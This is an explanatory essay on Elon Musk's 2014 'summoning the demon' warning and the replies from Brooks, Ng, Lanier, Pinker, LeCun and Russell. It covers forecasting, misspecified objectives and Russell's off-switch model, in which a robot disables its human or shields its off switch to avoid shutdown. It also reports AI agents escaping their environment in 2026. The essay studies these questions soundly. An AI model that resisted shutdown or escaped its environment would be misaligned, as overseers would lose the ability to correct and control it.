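# Elon Musk's 2014 "summoning the demon" warning about AI and the replies to it

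## What did Musk say at MIT in 2014, and what did he mean?

On 24 October 2014 Elon Musk, who runs the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that artificial intelligence was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat". He added that "with artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." That phrase made headlines in several countries and became shorthand for a range of warnings about AI. A number of roboticists, AI researchers and technology executives dismissed such warnings as alarmism, which they thought exaggerated a danger and did harm by spreading fear. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and others then answered these critics. Musk has kept to his view. In April 2026, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he helped to found, he told the jury that AI "could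 kill us all", as Fortune (2026) reported.

### The question and the answer

The event had little to do with AI. MIT's Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics was marking its hundredth year with a three-day symposium, and the head of the department, Jaime Peraire, interviewed Musk on stage. MIT News' *AeroAstro turns 100* covers reusable rockets and a colony on Mars but doesn't mention AI. SpacePolicyOnline's same-day summary, *Elon Musk*, lists AI in its last paragraph among "other topics", between space elevators and hyperloops. It puts the session at an hour and a half, about half of it audience questions. Some press reports wrongly called it an hour-long interview; the AI question comes 67 minutes into the video.

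The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* has the fullest transcript. An audience member asked Musk whether he planned to enter the field, what he thought of it in general, and whether it was anywhere near "ready for primetime". Musk answered only the general question. He said people should be "very careful" with AI and that, if he had to guess at the biggest existential threat, "it's probably that". He was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", perhaps national and international, so that nobody does "something very foolish". He then made the demon comparison, describing the man in the old stories who has his pentagram and holy water and is "sure he can control the demon", and said that this "doesn't work out".

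The questioner asked whether this meant no HAL 9000 on Mars, referring to the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Musk replied that HAL would be easy and, compared with what he had in mind, "like a puppy dog." Business Insider's *A Comment About Artificial Intelligence Left Elon Musk Frozen On Stage* recounts that a woman then asked about telecommunications, and Musk had to ask her to repeat the question because he had been "thinking about the AI thing".

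Musk's answer was a guess, a leaning towards oversight, and a joke with a serious point. Much of the press dropped the uncertainty from the first two. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), by a reporter who was there, quotes him as "increasingly inclined" to think there should be oversight, as does The Daily Dot. But Strange (2014), in *We are 'summoning the demon' with AI*, has Musk declare that there should be oversight, and Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, has him calling for an international regulatory framework. The oddest version is in Electrek's *Elon Musk* (2014), which changes "I'm increasingly inclined to think" to "Increasingly scientists think" and so attributes Musk's own view to scientists. Nearly everyone learned of the remark second-hand, so many people probably read a more confident version than the one he gave.

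### Which AI, and what kind of threat?

"Existential" has a technical meaning here. An existential risk is a danger that could kill all humans or permanently ruin humanity's future. Even a war that killed a billion people would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild.

"Artificial intelligence" is looser, and in 2014 people used it for at least three things:

- Narrow AI is a system built for one kind of task, such as recognising images or playing Go. Every AI product on sale in 2014 was of this sort.
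- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a typical person.
- Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field that matters.

Musk did not say which he meant. The puppy-dog line is a strong hint, since HAL can already converse, plan and run a spaceship, and Musk placed what he feared far above HAL. Three weeks later, a comment that appeared briefly under his name on the website Edge removed the doubt. It included the parenthesis "I'm not referring to narrow AI" and a passage about companies that expect to control "digital superintelligences". Musk wrote it in an email and did not mean it for publication, according to a spokesperson quoted in SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*.

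The vagueness made Musk's warning easy to misread. An AI researcher who replied within days in The Conversation pointed to IBM's Watson and Apple's Siri and suspected that AI's biggest threat was to people's jobs. That is reasonable for narrow AI, but it barely addresses a claim about machines that outthink everyone.

### Where the view came from

Musk invested in AI companies before he took a public position on AI. He was an early investor in DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014. *A.I. "is our biggest existential threat"*, a digest of two Guardian reports, says he also invested in Vicarious in March of that year. Vicarious was a San Francisco firm that wanted to build a computer that thinks like a person. Live Science noted that its other investors included Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook. Zuckerberg soon became one of Musk's best-known critics.

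On CNBC that June, Musk said he was not after a return. He wanted to "keep an eye on what's going on" in AI because there were "some scary outcomes", and he mentioned the film *The Terminator*, in a passage that Fortune (2017) later quoted. He added that the people in the film had not expected the outcome they got. When the hosts asked what anyone could do about the danger, he answered "I don't know", according to a catalogue of his statements kept by Emerj, a company that publishes research on AI in business.

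On 2 August Musk tweeted that *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, was worth reading, and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second tweet he hoped that humans are "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to something larger. *Will the machines take over?* in The Christian Science Monitor reports that he also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*. Around this time he joined the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). When CSER posted his MIT remarks, it said he had joined "several months ago".

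Musk's most useful earlier statement came on 6 October, less than three weeks before MIT, when he described how things might go wrong at a Vanity Fair conference in San Francisco. His scenario involved a machine engaged in "recursive self-improvement", which means that it rewrites itself into a better program, which is then better at rewriting itself, and so on. The machine's "utility function", the quantity it is built to maximize, is "detrimental to humanity". Geier (2014), in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, reported Musk's example of a program that is given the task of getting rid of spam and might determine that the surest method is to get rid of the humans who send it. This is a misspecified objective, a goal that leaves out something its makers care about, in this case the senders' survival.

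Musk also said at that conference that Mars would be a poor refuge, since the catastrophe would probably follow people there. At MIT he spent much of his time presenting a Mars colony as "insurance" against extinction on Earth. The two statements are consistent and may explain why he ranked AI first, because by his own account it was the extinction risk that his rockets offered little protection against. This is an inference, since he did not draw that connection at MIT.

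### Reading the demon

In the stories Musk had in mind, a magician summons the demon because he wants something from it. He knows the demon is dangerous, so he draws a pentagram, but he is wrong to trust it. Read literally, the image implies that the people building AI will be sure of their safeguards and that the safeguards will fail. Musk made the same point plainly in the Edge comment. He wrote that the leading companies were aware of the danger but thought themselves able to "shape and control" such machines, and added, "That remains to be seen". This is much milder than "Doesn't work out", and probably closer to what he would have defended under questioning.

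Demons hate people and are supernatural, so a listener could easily conclude that Musk expected computers to become evil, and that he was talking about the occult rather than engineering. The spam example requires neither idea. The filter has no feelings about anyone, and it is dangerous because it pursues a badly specified goal very competently. At least one journalist saw this at the time. Vice's *Elon Musk* interpreted the remark using Bostrom's book and borrowed the phrase "extinction by side-effect" from Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's institute. But that interpretation had to come from outside the remark, and Musk's own fondness for *The Terminator* led most people to think of evil machines instead.

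Musk's image also leaves out how control would fail, when it would fail, and how likely that is. The questioner had practically asked for a date, but Musk gave a forecast only in the Edge comment, where he put "something seriously dangerous" within five years, or ten at most. As for probability, he sounds certain when he says "doesn't work out", but not when he says "if I had to guess" a few sentences earlier.

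Musk's call for regulators also fits awkwardly with his image of the demon. If every summoner fails, the sensible rule is to forbid summoning, since an inspector who checks the pentagram is no help. Yet Musk asked for oversight, not a ban. The next year he helped to create OpenAI. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) described its explicit goal as building superintelligence with safeguards to keep it under control, which is the magician's plan. So either Musk did not take his own image entirely literally, or he thought that someone would perform the ritual anyway and that a careful magician was better than a careless one. In testimony in April 2026, he compared AI to a "very smart child" and said that once it grows up "you can't control that child", but you can bring it up to be honest and good (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This comparison suits his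 position better, because a child who escapes control might still turn out well.

### The argument he would have needed

A metaphor cannot be right or wrong in the way an argument can. To get from "people are developing AI" to what Musk concluded at MIT, one needs something like this:

1. People can build a superintelligence, and unless something stops them, someone will.
2. Once it is running, it could defeat attempts to correct it or switch it off.
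3. There is a real chance that it will pursue an objective that ends in human extinction or permanent ruin, although its makers want no such thing.
4. The makers will not find this out in time, because they will trust safeguards that do not hold.
5. The resulting danger is greater than that from nuclear war, pandemics or any other candidate.
6. Government oversight that starts early would reduce it.

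Premises 1 to 4 are enough for an existential risk. Calling it the *biggest* one also requires premise 5, and the case for regulators rests on premise 6. Musk's demon metaphor at MIT expressed premise 4, the misplaced trust. In the Vanity Fair talk, he gave most of premise 3 and, with self-improvement, a reason to believe premise 2. In the Edge comment, he asserted premise 1 and attached a date to it. In 2014 he offered almost no support for premises 5 and 6 beyond the line about nukes and the remark about foolishness.

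The researcher in The Conversation challenged premise 5 by asking what "biggest" means. If it means most certain to destroy mankind, a large asteroid is worse. If it means most likely to do serious harm soon, most scientists would name climate change or an Ebola pandemic. The question is fair, though the word "existential" partly answers it. A ranking of existential risks has to consider both how likely each event is and how likely it would be to end humanity. A large asteroid strike would end humanity but is very rare, while an Ebola outbreak would be very unlikely to do so.

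Musk's guess is also weaker than it sounds, because it only compares AI with other threats. AI could be the biggest existential threat with a one per cent chance of disaster, if all the others were less likely. A critic who shows that catastrophe is improbable has therefore not yet contradicted him. Although his demon metaphor made the threat sound enormous, Musk had not shown that it was large in absolute terms.

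### Who was answering what

Few of the best-known dismissals of AI risk from these years were rebuttals of the demon remark, though people often present them that way. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) criticized Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking in *The Myth Of AI*, but he was responding to a CNBC report from June, four months before the MIT talk. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote his November 2014 essay against a group of prominent people from outside AI research. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, aimed his 2015 joke about overpopulation on Mars at the fear of killer robots in general. Zuckerberg and his head of AI research, Yann LeCun, did argue with Musk himself, over dinner, but Metz connects that evening with the warning about nukes.

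Musk's views in June and October were much the same, so an argument that refutes one may well refute the other. Still, each reply needs to be checked against the statement it addresses. Evidence that AGI was far away in 2014 counts heavily against the five-year forecast on Edge, but much less against his MIT remark, which gave no date.

| Date | Speaker | Occasion | Whom or what it addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
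| June 2014 | Roger McNamee, technology investor | CNBC | Apparently Musk's CNBC interview that month |
| Late October 2014 | An AI researcher | Article in The Conversation | The MIT remark, which it quotes |
| November 2014 | Rodney Brooks | Essay | Prominent people outside AI, as a group |
| 14 November 2014 | Lanier | Essay on Edge | Musk and Hawking, by way of a June news report |
| November 2014 | Stuart Russell | Comment on Edge | The discussion that Lanier's essay opened |
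| 19 November 2014 | Mark Zuckerberg, Yann LeCun and colleagues | Private dinner in Palo Alto | Musk in person, on his warnings in general |
| March 2015 | Andrew Ng | Conference talk | Fear of killer robots in general |
| July 2017 | Mark Zuckerberg | Live video on Facebook | Musk's views on AI, and "naysayers" |
| March 2018 | Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI | Amazon's conference in Palm Springs | Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster who shared Musk's worry |

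## Was it too early to worry?

Rodney Brooks and Andrew Ng made the best-known arguments that Musk and others were worrying too soon. Both built working systems and thought outsiders had mistaken progress in narrow AI for progress towards AGI. Brooks argued mainly that dangerous AI was very far off. Ng agreed, but made the more interesting point that nobody could yet do useful work on the problem.

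### Centuries, or a lizard with luck

In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, published on the robotics site Robohub on 11 November 2014, Brooks wrote that he thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He argued that such a machine would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools that could outdo people's, and enough insight into humans to outwit them. He expected each of these to be much harder than getting a winged machine to land on a branch. Engineers had managed that only recently, after more than a century of flying machines, and they succeeded because someone worked out the equations, not because computers got faster.

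Brooks also pointed to the Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner from his former company iRobot. It can find its way around a rearranged room, but it has no concept of humans and treats them as obstacles like any other. Doug Lenat had spent twenty years on Cyc, a collection of millions of hand-written logical sentences meant to give computers common sense, but researchers still struggled to do much with it. Brooks guessed that with spectacular luck the next 30 years might bring AI with "the intentionality of a lizard".

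In the same essay, Brooks cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions, made since 1950, about when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' predictions were no different from those of non-experts, and forecasters strongly favoured dates 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the estimate of "centuries", which was also a guess.

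### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng's comparison comes from an interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, which Robohub shared on 27 February 2015, before the conference talk that March. Asked about people like Musk and Hawking, Ng said he saw no realistic path from the software his field was shipping to software that could "turn evil". He said human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. A translation program had already processed more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, but it still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction as much, so he reasoned that people must learn in some other way.

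He then imagined colonists on Mars dying of pollution hundreds of years from now, and someone asking how he could fail to care about them. He would answer that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years ("I don't know", he added), but that was too far away for him to know how to work on it productively, and he was more worried about jobs.

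It could have been too early for productive safety work even if AGI were only 30 years away rather than centuries, because engineers who had no idea what it would look like might be unable to design safeguards for it.

That point mostly disappeared as the line spread. In March 2016 Ng told a conference that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars", as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. This version shifted the subject from what he chose to work on to what anyone should worry about. His view was milder than the slogan suggests. He didn't object to committees studying the question as long as he didn't have to sit on one. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, an answer on Quora, he replaced the killer robots with "AI evil superintelligence" and added that we haven't even landed on Mars.

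Other people then dropped the word "today". It is missing from the physicist Max Tegmark's version on the quotation site Quotewise and from the version in *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017). The latter also ends with "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out", which is in none of the three earlier versions. Ng had said that he didn't know how to work on the problem now, and it is a much stronger claim that there will be time later. *AI's Promise and Risks* also uses the quotation in a discussion of autonomous weapons, which do not require AGI.

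### What follows from not knowing the date

Rob Bensinger answered Brooks in January 2015 in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of AGI. He accepted that faster computers would not produce AGI by themselves, but argued that "nobody knows" was not a reason to "relax". Sotala, whose study Brooks was citing, had made the same objection in a comment. Sotala took the study to mean that human-level AI might come soon or might take a long time, and that people should not be too confident either way.

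Bensinger used flight as an example. Given the long list of failures, a well-informed person in 1850 could reasonably have doubted that anyone would fly within 60 years. But that person had no grounds for saying that flight was centuries away, because knowing that would have required a good theory of flight. Bensinger admitted that AI researchers might instead be in the position of someone in 1750.

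This counts against Brooks's use of the failed forecasts, but he had other evidence. His examples suggest that several hard inventions were still needed, which would probably take longer than one. However, the examples show how hard the approaches tried by 2014 were, and they provide little evidence about an approach nobody had tried.

Bensinger also argued that the date of AGI should be compared with the date of *safe* AGI. Learning that AGI was 200 years away would be little consolation if safe AGI was 250 years away. The numbers are invented, but he gave a reason why safety might come later. He quoted the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, who observed that researchers are rarely interested in securing a capability until someone has shown that it is possible, and that security costs money without adding features.

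Ng could accept all of this and still ask what anyone should do now. Bensinger replied that cryptographers were already designing codes to withstand quantum computers that did not yet exist. That is a fair precedent, although the cryptographers had a precise mathematical description of what a quantum computer could do, and nobody had one for AGI.

### Russell's analogies

Stuart Russell offered three comparisons of his own, the earliest in reply to Brooks. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a leading authority on the atom, called the hope of getting power from it "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction while crossing a London street. Russell (2014) concluded in *Of myths and moonshine* that the decisive idea can come within hours of an expert calling something impossible.

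Rutherford's remark is famous because it was wrong, and people forget the sceptics who were right. Szilard also had only an idea at first. He did not demonstrate the reaction he needed in uranium until March 1939, so physicists had more than five years between the idea and the experiment. But Russell used the story only to show that the possibility was more than infinitesimal, and one good example is enough for that.

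In October 2019 Russell replied to Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody can say in advance how long a solution will take. This refutes the idea that a distant danger can always wait. It does not answer Ng's point about productive work, since astronomers would know the asteroid's path and engineers would know roughly what they had to deflect. Unlike AGI, the collision would also be certain.

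In another reply, Russell reworked Ng's Mars comparison, likening AI research to a plan to resettle humanity on Mars without considering air, water or food. Ng had made the danger a remote side effect of something that may never happen, whereas in Russell's version people are already spending heavily on the trip and the danger is part of it. Russell's version seems to describe AI research better, since the field's stated aim was to build more capable machines. It is weaker on how obvious the problem is, because everyone knows that people need air, and the first crew to run short would warn the rest. The two sides disagreed about whether AGI has any comparable need and whether an early failure would leave time to fix it.

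### A worked example

In 2013, researchers asked the most cited authors in AI when machines would match a typical person in most jobs, which is close to AGI. According to MIRI, the median answers were a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070, assuming that science continues without interruption.

Suppose that making AGI safe takes 20 years of work and that the work starts in 2015, so that it ends in 2035. Between 2024 and 2050 the chance of AGI rises by 40 percentage points in 26 years, or about 1.5 points a year if the rise is steady. By 2035 it stands at 10 + 11 × (40/26), which is about 27%. That is the chance that AGI arrives before anyone is ready. Other preparation times, and a start ten years later, give these results:

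| Years of preparation needed | Chance that AGI comes first, starting in 2015 | Chance that AGI comes first, starting in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 27% |
| 20 | 27% | 42% |
| 30 | 42% | 60% |
| 40 | 60% | 80% |

On these numbers, waiting ten years costs between 15 and 20 percentage points.

The study that Brooks cited gives Ng some reason to reject the survey, but it is still hard to get the risk down to zero. Someone might think there is an even chance that AGI is more than 300 years away, and take "nobody knows" to mean that every year carries the same small chance of a breakthrough. That person should still put the probability of AGI within 20 years at about 4.5%. A much lower estimate requires a positive reason to rule out the early years. Ng did offer one, which was that no known algorithm led to AGI.

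He could also point out that 27% is not the chance of a disaster. If unprepared AGI had a one in twenty chance of ending in catastrophe, the overall risk would be a little over 1%. That is a high risk of human extinction, though perhaps not high enough that every AI researcher should stop their current work.

His best reply is that the table assumes a year of work in 2015 is as useful as a year of work later. If useful work cannot begin until machines look something like AGI, starting in 2015 gains nothing and the two columns should be identical. So the arithmetic supports an early start only if early work helps, and the survey contains no information about whether it does.

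### Does a defence of Bostrom also defend Musk?

Bensinger was mainly defending Bostrom, who had not claimed that AGI was near. Bostrom thought the surveyed experts gave too little weight to late dates. Their median estimates put the chance of AGI at 90% by the 2070s, and he thought that was too high even for 2100. He did expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, but that could be true even if AGI was a long way off.

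Musk recommended Bostrom's book without adopting its caution about dates. His comment on Edge put the danger ten years away at most. Benson (2014) reported this for the news agency UPI on 16 November, in *Elon Musk thinks robots could turn on us*, and added that a visitor took a screenshot of the comment before Edge's publisher, John Brockman, removed it, and posted the screenshot to Reddit. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* quotes Musk's reasoning that AI was growing "at a pace close to exponential" and that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast. As an early investor in DeepMind, he may well have seen something that others hadn't, but they had no way to check it.

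Bensinger's defence covers the undated MIT remark but not the Edge forecast, because if nobody knows when AGI will come, nobody knows that serious danger is at most ten years away. Brooks's essay appeared days before the press reported Musk's forecast and was not a reply to it, but his scepticism about predictions applies to it well.

### AlphaGo

On 27 January 2016 DeepMind unveiled AlphaGo, a program that months earlier had beaten the European champion of the board game Go, Fan Hui, by five games to none. Top researchers had expected to wait another decade for such a program, and Metz reports that LeCun had called its existence unlikely two weeks before the announcement. In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the best player of the previous decade. Ng gave his "killer robots today" version of the Mars line the day after AlphaGo's first win against Lee.

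AlphaGo was narrow AI that could only play Go, so it did not refute Brooks or Ng on AGI, but it did weaken the assumption that experts would see a big advance coming. People who expect fast progress make mistakes too. In the same month as LeCun's remark, Musk tweeted that in about two years a Tesla owner in Los Angeles would be able to summon a car from New York, but two years later no owner could (Fortune recalled the prediction in 2022).

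The match also seems to have changed how people at the leading labs thought about preparation. By 2018, three years after Ng's interview, people who built leading systems believed there was something useful to do. DeepMind and OpenAI both had research groups for AI safety, and DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis, who considered Musk's views extreme, told Metz that the field should "use the downtime, when things are calm" to prepare.

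### How the forecasts look in late 2026

Musk's forecast was wrong, but not by very much. The ten years he gave ended in November 2024 without anything on the scale he feared, though that October he was still calling AI a "significant existential threat" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). In August 2026, 21 months after his deadline, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI paused part of its work on frontier models in response, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In the Edge comment, Musk had doubted that companies could stop bad systems "escaping into the Internet", so this is the kind of event he meant, though it was nowhere near an extinction.

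Brooks's forecast has done worse. He wrote that deep learning, the technique behind the image recognition of 2014, did not help a machine know what a cat is as distinct from a dog, or explain how it knows. Models built on deep learning now do both with ease. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, brought major gains in science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work, with 18 of the 30 years he allowed for his lizard still to go. He was closer to right about machines with bodies. Robohub reported in November 2026 that AI100, a long-running study of the field based at Stanford, lists AI for robots among the open grand challenges.

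Ng once thought general intelligence might take hundreds or thousands of years (Stanford News, *Stanford's Robot Makers*). By February 2026 he expected it to take decades, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*, and his definition was demanding, since it required AGI to do any intellectual task that a human can. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher formerly at OpenAI, put AGI at least ten years away in an interview covered by Fortune (2025), before any of the 2026 models existed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, thinks AGI is already here, though Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, notes that nobody agrees on what the term means. If AGI only has to match a typical person, the best systems of late 2026 are at least close to it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal to spread the move from AGI to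 superintelligence over perhaps a decade, because its proponents fear that it could otherwise take a single year.

The safety work is not finished. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. If this work began in 2015, it has already taken more than the ten years in the top row of the table, and Bensinger's guess that safety would lag behind capability looks right.

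Ng could answer that an eleven-year head start was not enough, perhaps because the early researchers were preparing for machines unlike the ones that came. He had partly foreseen this. In his Quora answer he wrote that nearly all the value of deep learning still came from labelled data, that he and others hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabelled data, and that nobody could predict when it would happen. Large language models, which learn mostly by predicting unlabelled text, were that breakthrough, and they arrived within a few years. Ng was right about which advance was missing and that nobody could predict when it would come, so he had no good grounds for saying "hundreds of years".

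## Would a machine need malice to be dangerous?

Someone who expected AGI within ten years could still think Musk's demon comparison was nonsense. A demon wishes people harm, and several critics replied that computers don't wish for anything. They thought Musk had applied an idea from religion, or from human nature, to software.

### Machines without wishes

In the Robohub essay that put dangerous AI centuries away, Brooks wrote that deep learning gives a machine no "intent" and no overarching "wants", and he thought a machine without intent could not be evil towards people. He thought the Roomba might be the most purposeful robot in the world, but its "rudimentary understanding of dirt" amounted to circling over a spot until the rattling in its suction system died down. The philosopher John Searle, whose review of Bostrom's book MIRI quoted, argued that a malicious machine would need real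 motives, that real motives require consciousness, and that computers have neither.

Lanier thought the mistake was putting "a layer of religious thinking" on top of the technical field of AI. In his account, believers expect an end of days, after which a supreme being runs the world and people live in "terrified awe" of it. He said this kind of belief has usually served a priesthood. Translation software, for instance, depends on examples taken every day from millions of human translators, and nobody pays them for it because everyone credits the machine.

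A demon held off with holy water fits this diagnosis rather well, but a belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. Lanier also had another argument. He imagined a cheap 3-D-printed drone that kills people, and said it makes no difference whether teenagers or an AI sends it out, because the harm comes from the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world. He concluded that society should control drones and stop worrying about algorithms. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) compared this to saying that humans rule the planet because of their actuators and not their intelligence. The comparison seems right. Controlling drones is sensible, but a machine that could outthink people might find some other way to act, including by paying or persuading them.

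In a December 2014 article, reposted as *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014), Oren Etzioni replied to Musk and Hawking by name and said that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". A calculator does not start doing sums on its own, and IBM's Watson, which had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was not "champing at the bit" to play *Wheel of Fortune*. Computer viruses are autonomous but not intelligent. Etzioni was right that a machine can have either property without the other, but someone may still build a machine with both. Companies had a commercial reason to try, since a program that needs less supervision is worth more.

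Etzioni later opened a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology with the demon remark. In O'Reilly's *What AI needs is a dose of realism*, he complained that neither side had data and that both relied on metaphors such as the demon.

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In his view, despots want to dominate because natural selection shaped humans that way. He described intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, so the goal itself has to come from somewhere else.

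LeCun told the BBC that there would be no *Terminator*, because nobody would build robots with human drives such as hunger, reproduction or self-preservation. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote in Scientific American that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do".

### Russell's reply

Most of Pinker's argument is correct, and the people he was criticizing agreed with it. MIRI called the idea of a megalomaniac AI "anthropomorphism" and welcomed Pinker's distinction between intelligence and goals, which Bostrom also made. But the distinction is awkward for Pinker, because if a very intelligent machine need not want power, it also need not care about anything that people care about.

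Stuart Russell built his reply on this in the November 2014 Edge comment that also contained the Rutherford story. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* reproduces the central passage. His concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". The argument goes like this:

1. A capable system chooses actions that do well by some objective, which a human designer presumably wrote.
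2. That objective may leave out things people value, because human values are very hard to pin down.
3. Staying switched on and having more resources help with almost any objective. A sufficiently capable system will therefore pursue both as instrumental goals, meaning that it pursues them only because they help it to do its task.

None of these steps involves hatred or consciousness, so the argument would be unaffected even if Searle is right that machines have no real motives. Deep Blue had no wish, in Searle's sense, to beat Garry Kasparov at chess, but it beat him anyway. MIRI also gave an example from finance that involved no malice. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost $440 million.

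Russell supported the second step with mathematics. Suppose the state of the world depends on *n* variables and the objective includes only *k* of them. A system that optimizes the objective will often push the other variables to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables. He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

The qualifier "often" is needed because an optimizer gains nothing by changing a variable that has no effect on its score. The danger arises when variables compete for a resource such as money, time or space, because whatever goes to an unscored variable can't be used to raise the score.

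A machine can neglect safety without malice. Suppose it has a budget of 10 to divide between output and safety, and its score counts only output. Each unit it spends on safety instead of output lowers the score by one point, so the best split is 10 for output and 0 for safety.

The example also shows why capability matters. On average, a poor optimizer that tries one random split leaves 5 for safety. One that tries nine random splits and keeps the one with the best score leaves 1, and one that tries 99 leaves 0.1. (The formula is 10/(*m* + 1) for *m* tries.) The objective is equally bad each time, but the weak optimizer does less harm because it is worse at maximizing it.

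The designer can of course change the score:

| What the score rewards | Output | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 10 | 0 |
| Output plus half of safety | 10 | 0 |
| Output, provided that safety gets at least 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Output multiplied by safety | 5 | 5 |

Rewarding the machine for spending on safety changes nothing if output still earns more reward per unit spent. Requiring a minimum spend on safety works, although the machine will spend exactly that minimum. Safeguards can therefore solve the problem if the designer thought of the right ones. If a budget of 10 also has to cover privacy but nobody specified that, a machine with a safety minimum of 3 will spend 7 on output, 3 on safety and nothing on privacy.

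Pinker anticipated this worry. He described an AI so clever at pursuing one goal that it would "run roughshod over the others", and replied that engineers would add safeguards along the way, as they had with table saws and space heaters. He thought progress would be slow, with "humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". This is a much better objection than the one about alpha males, but it concerns engineering and timing, not whether machines have wishes.

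### LeCun and Russell argue it out

Russell's third step is more controversial and led to a public quarrel. In a 2017 interview with Vanity Fair, Russell said LeCun's view of self-preservation was "simply and mathematically false", because a robot told to fetch the coffee can't fetch it "if it's dead". The two argued directly on Facebook in October 2019, below LeCun's link to the Scientific American article. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread.

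Russell described a toy model in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off first, and the robot has a button that disables the human. If the reward is 1 and the chance of being switched off is 1%, the robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, so the best policy is to press. The same holds for any chance above zero. Russell said the point "cannot be addressed because it's a simple mathematical observation".

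LeCun replied that he understood the argument perfectly well but thought it mattered only in a "fantasy world" where people clever enough to build superintelligence were foolish enough to give it such an objective. His reasons included these:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to stay on.
- Designers would put safeguards in the objective, and a way to add more when something unforeseen went wrong.
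- A second machine, built only to stop the first, would beat it if both had similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones.

He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, and asked "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?"

The safeguard does work in the toy model. If the objective subtracts 0.02 for pressing the button, the expected value is 0.98 for pressing and 0.99 for not pressing, so the robot leaves the human alone. But the penalty covers only the button. Zador, arguing that a powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, suggested that it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. This would avoid the penalty, and Russell pointed out that it was another of the things he was trying to prevent.

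LeCun's point holds for the coffee task, but it fails for a task with no natural end, such as making as much money as possible on the stock market. Another commenter, Elliot Olds, had raised that example at the start of the thread.

LeCun said in the debate that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell answered that this supported his point, because a very powerful system had been running on the wrong objective. LeCun found the story "unremarkable" because, in his view, the company had corrected side effects after they appeared, as people do with laws and contracts.

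By then they disagreed much less than their insults suggested. LeCun accepted that designing good objectives is hard and that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so it must be possible to change the objectives. His argument no longer depended on machines having no drives, and he called instrumental goals "much weaker drives of behavior" than built-in ones. Zador granted that getting machines to share human values was an important unsolved problem. Russell conceded less. He said that pressing the button was optimal in the model "as I defined it", which leaves open how closely real systems resemble the model, and he acknowledged that Facebook had been able to reset its objective. He did not really answer the idea of a guardian machine, beyond joking that the gun lobby would approve.

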